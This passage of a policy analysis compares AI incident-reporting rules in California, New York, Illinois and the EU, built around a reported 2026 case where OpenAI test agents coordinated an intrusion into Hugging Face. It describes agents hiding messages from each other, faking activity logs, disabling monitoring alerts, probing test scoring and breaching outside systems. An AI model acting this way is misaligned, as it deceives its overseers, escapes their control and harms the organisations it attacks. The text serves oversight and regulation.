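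OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody died or was injured. SB 53 also lists autonomous cyberattacks under catastrophic risk, but only those that cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Access to five datasets falls far below either threshold.

Deception is the only category that doesn't require harm, and it fits the intrusion best. METR, which investigated the attack, found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article from the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

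However, the law excludes deception that occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exclusion applies only to the deception category, and "this behavior" means deceiving the developer. Kodama and Chen also read it as covering tests designed to make models deceive. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not apply. KQED and Mission Local describe the exclusion too broadly, as if it covered safety evaluations in general.

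The agency's conclusion is easier to defend on the size of the risk. It could reasonably say that agents cheating on a test did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. But the opposite conclusion would also have fit the wording fairly well, since hundreds of agents had evaded their developer's monitoring and attacked a company together.

#### The late amendment

Legislators added the requirement of actual harm late in the passage of SB 53. The committee had approved an earlier version of the bill by 10 votes to 0. The version of 5 September 2025, eight days before the final Senate vote, limited "certain categories of critical safety incidents" to those that actually result in harm. The committee lists this among the changes that answered opponents' concerns.

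It does not name the categories, but they are probably compromised weights and loss of control, because both definitions now require death or bodily injury. If the law covered any loss of control of a frontier model, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the intrusion.

Opponents had a reason to want a narrower definition, since injury is fairly easy to establish, whereas companies and officials could argue at length about what counts as a loss of control. But a definition based on harm leaves out near misses, and the Hugging Face intrusion was arguably one. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because they reveal weaknesses before anyone dies.

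### The hearing of 10 August

On 10 August, the Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the attack fell below the reporting threshold. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. In other words, legislators wrote the reporting duty for more dangerous models than those of 2025. She added that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

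Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public can't tell whether a company has had no reportable incidents, has reported one confidentially or has failed to report one. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the Legislature and the governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but without naming the companies. If the office applies the law as it did in August, the first summary will not include the intrusion.

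### The same event under three sets of rules

The table applies the rules of California, New York and the EU to the intrusion. The New York law does not take effect until January 2027, so its column is hypothetical. "Interpretation" marks the answers that depend on how an authority reads the text.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain deception of the developer | Similar to SB 53 (interpretation) | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach |
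| Clock | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 to 15 days for other incidents |
| Deadline after discovery on 20 July | 4 August | 23 July | 25 July |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | New York State | European AI Office |
| Does the public learn of it? | Not from the report, which is confidential | Probably not from the report (interpretation) | Not from the report, which goes to the AI Office |
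| Does the intrusion count? | No, according to the state; deception is arguable (interpretation) | Probably the same answer as in California (interpretation) | Probably, as a cybersecurity breach (interpretation) |

New York's 72-hour deadline is the shortest in the table for this event, but Kodama and Chen describe the RAISE Act as otherwise quite similar to SB 53. If New York officials apply a similar threshold in the same way, a company would not have to report the event at all.

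The EU Code is more likely to cover the intrusion because a serious cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody is hurt. The intrusion might qualify even if the Code covers only breaches of the developer's own systems, as its example of stolen model weights could suggest. The agents had compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems.

It is less clear whether the Code covers all the models involved, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI might therefore have argued that the rules did not cover the unreleased model, though this argument would have been harder to make for a model it had already released. The Commission also could not penalise a breach until 2 August, almost two weeks after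 OpenAI's discovery.

The rules also differ in how much a report must contain. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The EU Code requires a company to analyse the root cause, describe the chain of events and explain its corrective measures. The company must also send updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A Californian report on the intrusion could have been a single page, with much less information than OpenAI eventually made public.

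### Whether SB 1047 would have helped

Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong, though unfinished. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have covered the intrusion. He was running for Congress, so he had an interest in being proved right.

SB 1047's text nevertheless supports him. It would have required developers to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours about any safety incident that increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The incidents it listed included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. California might still have had to argue that an attack on Hugging Face showed an increased risk of much worse harm, but this would have been easier than proving an injury, since none occurred.

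It is harder to know whether the bill would have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode points to the bill's mandatory audits and its duty to take precautions against a loss of control. An auditor might have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment, but a yearly audit could have missed it, particularly if OpenAI had built or changed the environment since the last audit.

Governor Newsom's office replied that SB 53 had addressed frontier AI after the veto and "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That description is only partly true of the incident rules. The Department of Technology's annual recommendations concern only the definitions that determine who has to report. Changing what companies have to report takes a new bill, and the law doesn't require any agency to propose one.

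The Office of Emergency Services has a better argument for SB 53's present threshold. AI companies suffer ordinary cybersecurity incidents, and an office that received a report on every stolen password could miss the serious ones. But legislators could include incidents like the intrusion and still exclude ordinary ones, for example by covering only attacks that a model carries out without authorisation.

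Eight members of Congress had asked Newsom to reject SB 1047, arguing that it was based on "hypothetical" dangers. Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret opposing it. Khanna wants federal regulation instead.

### What the public learned without a duty to report

OpenAI published its own report on the intrusion and gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, access to investigate. The public learned from them that about 1,200 agents had found an improvised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers, as was commonly believed.

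OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. Mission Local reports that it covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine:

- how effective OpenAI's relevant safeguards were
- how far its security failures extended
- how well it had investigated and fixed the problem
- whether it had acted appropriately on what it knew at the time.

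The resulting account describes in detail what the agents did but contains very little about the managers' actions. Calvin thought the researchers had done a good job, but that the account largely omitted OpenAI's organisational failures. For a regulator, the most important question is probably what the company knew in May, because the answer would show whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack.

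OpenAI did keep looking for other incidents. By the end of September it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026). It was searching about 50 petabytes of training and evaluation data, using some 7,000 graphics processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and expected the work to take months. Two days of this search cost as much as SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. OpenAI evidently had stronger reasons than the fine to search, such as its customers' trust and the investigations already under way.

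#### Incidents at other companies

In July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment. KQED noted that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others did not mean their models had never done so. AWP's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken* reports that Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations, and that intrusions by Google and Meta models during tests also became known.

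More cases followed in the autumn. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their lawsuit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), alleges that AI agents gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to Philadelphia's police. ABC News had attributed the false report to an Anthropic model.

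One of OpenAI's later disclosures may fit SB 53's definition of a reportable incident better than the Hugging Face attack. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this by deceiving OpenAI during ordinary work, the law's exclusion for evaluations would not apply, and the state would only have to decide whether their behavior materially increased catastrophic risk.

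The first disclosures may have encouraged other companies to look for similar incidents and admit them. But a company that describes its failures gives evidence to regulators and potential plaintiffs, while a competitor that says nothing may escape attention. This is a collective-action problem similar to the one that affects pauses, and a duty to report that applied to all companies would make silence less attractive.

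### Proposals to change SB 53

OpenAI's request to California, which Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* dates to 22 August, would close part of the gap. OpenAI wants developers to monitor for incidents in which a model could get past another company's security controls and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

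This describes the Hugging Face attack almost exactly. Such a definition would cover an attack during a test, wouldn't require an injury and would leave out ordinary cybersecurity incidents, which answers the state's objection. Monitoring would also help because the reporting deadline starts only at discovery. But a duty to monitor wouldn't require developers to report what they find, so legislators would have to add such conduct to the definition of a critical safety incident before the state could count on hearing about it.

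Newsom has since signed an executive order to speed up the state's oversight of AI. It calls for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, although he had vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. He also signed two bills meant to strengthen AI safeguards. None of these steps is known to have changed SB 53's definition of an incident by early December.

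### The Attorney General's investigation and lawsuit

The state investigated even without a reportable incident. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company.

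On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on two claims, neither of them under SB 53. In one, he accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety, in violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In the other, he calls its testing a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that interferes with rights shared by a community.

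According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of losing control of agents during testing but had made only 27 public, Xinhua reports. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. The state needed an investigation to learn the number, but a broader reporting law could have required OpenAI to disclose the incidents to the state as they happened.

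According to the state, even the subpoena had limited success. The complaint describes OpenAI's response as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages, according to a CyberScoop report cited in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and objects that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta partly support this objection, but they do not rebut the claim that OpenAI ignored warnings before July.

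The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

This is less than OpenAI spends in a day on its search for further incidents. A court could count violations differently, for instance by including each misleading statement. The state's other requests could cost OpenAI far more. It is asking the court to make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations and end the practices the state considers unlawful. Such orders could set binding requirements for how OpenAI tests its models, which SB 53 leaves to the company. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

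## The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework but lets them choose the thresholds and safeguards. The European Union also leaves many of these choices to companies, but it describes in much more detail how to make them, and its regulator sees the results without redactions. Most of this detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, but the legal duties behind the Code apply whether or not a company signs it.

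### The duties in the Act and the details in the Code

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

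The Code fills in details that the Act doesn't specify, such as how thorough an evaluation must be and when a risk is low enough. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last of these, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), sets out ten commitments and concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

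Signing is voluntary because the Code is only one way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) says that signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But the drafters note that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the regulator could still question a signatory that kept every commitment in it.

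### What a signatory does for one new model

Suppose a developer wants to release its first model with systemic risk in the EU on Monday, 1 March 2027. Under the safety and security chapter, its schedule could look like this:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 January | Opens a public call for outside evaluators, if it has none |
| 1 February | Starts evaluations that need 20 business days |
| 15 February | Last day to approve its safety framework |
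| 1 March | Releases the model and gives the AI Office a report on it |
| 22 March | Last day for the full report, if the AI Office accepts a delay |
| 1 September | Updates the report, if the model is still among its most capable |

The two earliest dates follow from periods that the Code gives as examples, so they are not strict deadlines.

The company writes a framework that sets out risk tiers and the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, and explain whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to proceed. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

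**Identifying risks.** The company must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. It must also search for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm.

Testers evaluating the model must try to bring out its full abilities, at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could, and must guard against the model deliberately performing badly. They should therefore have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company uses the test results and other evidence to estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be.

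Qualified, independent external evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The company can skip this step if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk, and must not create any materially different risk scenario. The company can also proceed without external evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must account for the extra uncertainty.

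The second exception is understandable, since few organisations can do this work, but it means a company could release its most dangerous model yet without outside testing.

**Deciding whether the risk is acceptable.** The company compares its results with its own risk tiers, which must be measurable, and adds a safety margin for problems such as flawed tests or safeguards that users might get around. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards or hold the model back, then repeat the assessment.

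This is close to a pause commitment, and the Code makes no exception for developers racing against careless competitors. Anthropic removed a similar pledge from its own policy in February 2026 but remained a signatory to the Code. However, each company defines "acceptable" for itself, so a developer might argue that a risk is acceptable because rival models already create it. It is unclear whether the AI Office would agree.

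By the day of release, the company must send the AI Office a model report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that conclusion. The report includes all relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators. If the AI Office believes that the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as an interim version explains the decision to proceed. The AI Office does not have to approve the model before release.

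After release, the company keeps monitoring the model, gives outside researchers free access to it and reports serious incidents. It must review its framework at least every 12 months and record any failure to follow it. Each update needs a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Unannounced changes are a common problem in published frameworks, but under the Code the AI Office has the full text of each version and can compare them itself. The public may get only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

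### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller companies, and the safety chapter probably doesn't apply to them.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful, Outlook Business reported at the time, and must now show in some other way that it meets those duties. The major Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed, according to a wiki article titled *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

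Meta is the most prominent company to refuse to sign the Code. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He has a point about its scope, because signatories promise to manage risks throughout development, while it is disputed how far the Act covers models not yet on the market. The Code's detailed rules for external evaluation also go further than the Act's general duty to evaluate models. His complaint about uncertainty is less convincing, because the Code makes the Act's duties less vague.

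Meta refused to sign the Code but must still comply with Article 55. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance through other means. For instance, it could submit its own framework and test results and argue that they achieve what the Act requires. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the alternative to signing as complying with the three chapters "another way". If the AI Office takes this view, it will judge Meta by much the same standard as the signatories, though Meta will have somewhat more freedom to choose its methods.

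### New practices and old ones with new names

Much of the Code describes what leading developers were already doing. The table compares some of its requirements with the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025.

| Requirement in the Code | Earlier frameworks | New? |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable risk tiers | Capability thresholds, often with vague wording | Mostly a new name |
| Safeguards for each tier | Common in if-then commitments | Mostly a new name |
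| A search for risks not yet on the company's list | Almost no framework had a process for this | Yes |
| Clear responsibility for risk among senior executives | Most did not mention such a person | Yes, for most companies |
| An internal audit or similar check | Seven of twelve scored zero | Yes, for many companies |
| An unredacted report on each model to a regulator | Companies published model cards of their own design | Yes |

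The Code's requirements for executives are stricter than they appear in the table. A large company can be presumed to have fulfilled this part of the Code only if it has a senior executive who monitors risk and is not also in charge of research or products. This separates the person who checks a model from those who want to release it.

Signing the Code may have influenced Google DeepMind's own framework. The February 2025 version had thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, but none for manipulation. The next version, published in September 2025, added one for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. Google had signed the Code less than two months earlier, and manipulation is one of its four compulsory risks, so the Code is a plausible reason for the addition. Another is that Google DeepMind had been researching manipulation for some time. The same revision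 removed a numerical value from a research threshold, so the framework covered more risks without becoming stricter overall.

xAI's switch in June 2026 from a numerical limit on dishonest answers to the EU's language of "systemic risk" looks more like relabelling. The Code requires measurable tiers, so the old number may have fitted it better than the new language does.

Published frameworks probably don't show the Code's full effect. A company could have appointed a risk executive or run extra tests for its model report without the public finding out. People outside the companies and the AI Office also can't easily judge the quality of the unpublished reports.

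### Uncertainty about what the rules require

The duties for new models took effect on 2 August 2025, only 23 days after the Commission published the Code, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach during that time as very cooperative. Providers of models placed on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

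Developers could use the first year to prepare, or treat it as a year in which they could break the rules without penalty. The frameworks don't show which was more common. Google DeepMind revised its framework early in the year, but OpenAI published its separate Frontier Governance Framework only in May 2026, about two months before enforcement began. California's law had taken effect in the meantime, so the European deadline may not explain OpenAI's timing.

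#### Open terms

Some of the Code's central terms are open to interpretation, and "acceptable" has no common definition. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, which gives a company little help in deciding how many tests to run. It defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, so the standard rises whenever the leading companies improve.

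The European Commission is still clarifying smaller points of the Code. In October 2026, more than 15 months after the Code appeared, it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of how to interpret the commitment on who is responsible for risk inside a company. The study includes a detailed checklist for the part that most needed clarification. Companies that had already assigned these responsibilities now have to check whether their assignments match the study's interpretation.

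Flexible terms are useful because a precise test written in 2025 might be useless for the models of 2027. But they also make it harder to fine companies, because a company can argue that it chose a reasonable reading, and the Commission would have to explain why its own reading was the only correct one.

#### Models that are still in testing

Some of the models involved in the summer's incidents were still in testing. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such models, as Constantin (2026) reported in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Some think it applies only to models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

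This answer would cover the most visible accidents, but the Commission could not act on a badly isolated test until something had gone wrong, even though the Code's signatories promise to manage such risks from the start. Companies could also challenge the official's interpretation in court.

#### What the Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It is easy to mistake it for a delay of the whole Act. What it mainly postponed was the set of rules for high-risk AI systems, a category that depends on what a system is used for and not on how capable the underlying model is. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

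- 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit checks, education and law enforcement, which the Act would otherwise have covered from August 2026
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

Legislators gave companies more time because technical standards were late and some countries had been slow to set up their authorities. The new deadlines are fixed dates, so companies cannot count on another extension if the standards are late again.

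The Omnibus did not postpone the duties of general-purpose model providers under Articles 53 and 55, or the Commission's power to fine those providers. A bank that uses AI to assess loans therefore got more time to comply, but the developer of the underlying model did not. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* reports that this ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

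### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, access models for its own evaluations, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled.

The AI Office used the mildest of these powers first. Later that month, it sent two sets of questions to AI companies. One covered safety, including protection against theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

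Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date must be closer to correct, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already described the requests on 26 August. According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request to a company that doesn't answer, then fine the company if it still doesn't respond.

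The Commission's language became sharper in the autumn. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and mentioned recalls as an option in extreme cases. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the requests had gone to OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies she did not identify, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

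On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen confirmed the companies had been reporting incidents to the AI Office. But she said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought this was partly because the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. If so, stricter reporting deadlines won't help much until companies monitor their agents better.

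These requests are a preliminary step, though some news outlets called them an investigation. By early December, the Commission was not known to have opened formal proceedings against a model provider or fined one. Four months is a short time for such a case, particularly one that could go to court.

#### Staff and political pressure

The AI Office is also small. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that it has 145 staff, with 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 staff, subject to the 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI wants the office to concentrate on the few companies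 with the most capable models, which seems sensible with so few people.

Any large fine would probably also provoke the US government. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. A developer may therefore doubt that the Commission would impose the maximum fine, even for a clear violation.

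#### The size of the fine

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage determines the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. For a developer with $20 billion a year, it is:

3% × $20 billion = $600 million

The maximum fine of $600 million is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The company would earn that amount in about 11 days, compared with 26 minutes for California's fine. In the earlier example, where a promised test would delay a new model, each day of delay cost about $5.5 million in sales. If the company were certain to be fined $600 million, the fine would exceed the sales lost from a delay of up to 109 days. If it saw only a 10 percent chance of that fine, the expected penalty would be $60 million, which would still exceed the sales lost from a delay of up to about 11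 days.

So even an unlikely European fine should persuade a company to run a test that takes a week. It might not persuade the company to hold back a model for several months, and for that decision a recall would matter more than a fine.

### Whether the Code delays European releases

Kaplan also warned that the Code would hold back the development and release of frontier models in Europe. The worry is reasonable in general, because European law has delayed AI products before. In 2023 Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU almost four months later than in the United States and Britain, following questions from the Irish data protection regulator. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models from the EU, citing the unpredictable regulatory environment, and Apple postponed its AI features there because of the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law.

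All of these delays happened before the Code existed, and the named causes were mostly privacy and competition rules, so they can't show that the Code delays releases. To show that, critics would need to compare release dates in Europe and the United States before and after August 2025, and separate the Code's effects from those of the other rules. In September, the Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU, information that would have made this comparison easier.

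The Code's timetable suggests a modest delay at most. The company in the example above starts looking for evaluators eight weeks before the release, but it could start while still training the model. A developer that already tests its models thoroughly would mainly have extra paperwork, and it can submit much of that up to three weeks late. A smaller company with its first model above the threshold would find the work harder, although the Code lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail in their reports.

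Some delays are also intended, because the Code requires a company to wait if it finds that a model's risks are unacceptable. A later release in Europe would then be evidence that the commitment works. Virkkunen told the news agency dpa that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. But a model held back only in Europe could still cause harm there, since cyberattacks and pathogens can cross borders.

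## State audit laws and the dispute over federal preemption

A frontier developer in the EU deals with one law and one main regulator. In the United States, it has to plan for three state laws, an executive order against state AI laws, and several federal bills that would replace the state laws or build on them. New York's RAISE Act and the first parts of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, and a new Congress starts work on its own rules that month. A company deciding today what to promise for 2028 doesn't know which of these rules it will have to follow.

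### The laws in New York and Illinois

New York's Senate approved the RAISE Act in June 2025, while Congress was debating a ban on state AI laws, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. The law closely resembles California's SB 53, although its first version also required outside evaluations. CSIS reports that legislators removed this requirement after fierce opposition, so a company only has to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator.

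Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
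| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes, with an anonymous channel inside the company |
| Can compliance with a federal rule count instead? | Yes, even if the rule requires no audit | Yes, even if the rule requires no audit | Only if the federal rules include independent audits |

The last row matters most for a company that expects Congress to act. Illinois officials must list any federal rules they consider at least equivalent to the state's, and a company that follows a listed rule counts as complying with the matching part of SB 315. A company could therefore meet the Illinois audit requirement by following a federal law, but only if that law also required audits.

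Illinois also copied California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face might go unreported there too.

Other states have made less progress. A Michigan bill also includes mandatory audits, but in mid-2026 it was not close to final approval. Virginia has told its officials to study whether licensed private bodies could verify AI companies' claims, according to DLA Piper (2026). Two California bills introduced in 2025 concern the auditors themselves. In its original form, AB 1405 called for a state register of AI auditors, where the public could report misconduct. SB 813 called for private bodies, approved by the Attorney General, to certify AI models. It would reward developers of certified models with a defence against some injury lawsuits, whereas Illinois penalises companies that refuse outside checks.

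### How the Illinois audit works

The audit duty applies to large frontier developers, which Illinois defines by the same computing and revenue thresholds as California. A company that qualifies later has 90 days before the duty begins.

Each company hires its own auditor. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety, that neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and that payment can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor that wants to be rehired the next year still has a reason to be lenient.

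The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's framework requirements. Since the company writes the framework, it sets much of the standard for its own audit.

The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied or materially deviated, assess the company's internal controls and governance, explain the methods used and disclose any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The company must keep the full text, but Illinois officials, unlike the EU's AI Office, do not automatically receive it.

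The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a company that breaks its own framework commits a violation. As in California, a large developer will probably worry more about the publicity than the fine.

Companies influenced these details. Anthropic supported the bill but was among those whose concerns led to amendments, the Daily Herald reports. Legislators clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should include and how auditors should protect proprietary information. They also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028. TechNet, a trade group, continued to object that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). TechNet has a point, because no settled standard exists for an effective AI audit.

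### What an auditor needs to reach a finding

Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model for knowledge of biological weapons, let no more than 50 employees access the model weights, and monitor what its models do inside the company.

To check the first promise, the auditor needs dated test results and, ideally, enough access to the model to repeat some of the tests. Checking the second requires access logs, and checking the third requires the alerts and records of what employees did about them. With the company's policies alone, the auditor can confirm only that it made the promises.

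SB 315 gives auditors access to "all necessary materials", according to DLA Piper's summary, but a company and its auditor may disagree about what is necessary. Goyal, Cen and Ho provide some evidence about what auditors need in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor and judge other models. They varied how far it could see inside a model, how many queries it could make and how much computing power it had, and measured its accuracy on three tasks.

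- **Estimating bias.** The probe estimated how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups of people. More queries and more computing power helped more than a view of the model's internal workings.
- **Detecting manipulation.** A dishonest developer answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Here, access to the model's internals was decisive.
- **Detecting lies.** The probe judged whether replies from four large language models were lies. Access to a single internal layer was crucial, while more queries and computing power helped modestly. With kinds of lies the probe had not seen in training, deeper access did not always help, but more computing power did.

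Goyal and colleagues conclude that the three resources are partly interchangeable, so a company that wants to protect its trade secrets could offer an auditor more queries instead of deeper access. This seems reasonable for measuring bias, but more queries are a poor substitute for access if the auditor suspects that the company is doctoring the answers. An auditor should be able to rule that out when the company controls the evidence.

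The exact results may not carry over to frontier models. The first two tasks used small models that the researchers trained, and none of the experiments covered company documents or logs, which an Illinois auditor will probably use most. But the experiments show that a general right of access is not enough, so a good audit law would give auditors the kind of access they need for the question they have to answer.

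The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how little access a company may offer when no law applies. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked on seven questions settled in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

### Whether audits reward modest promises

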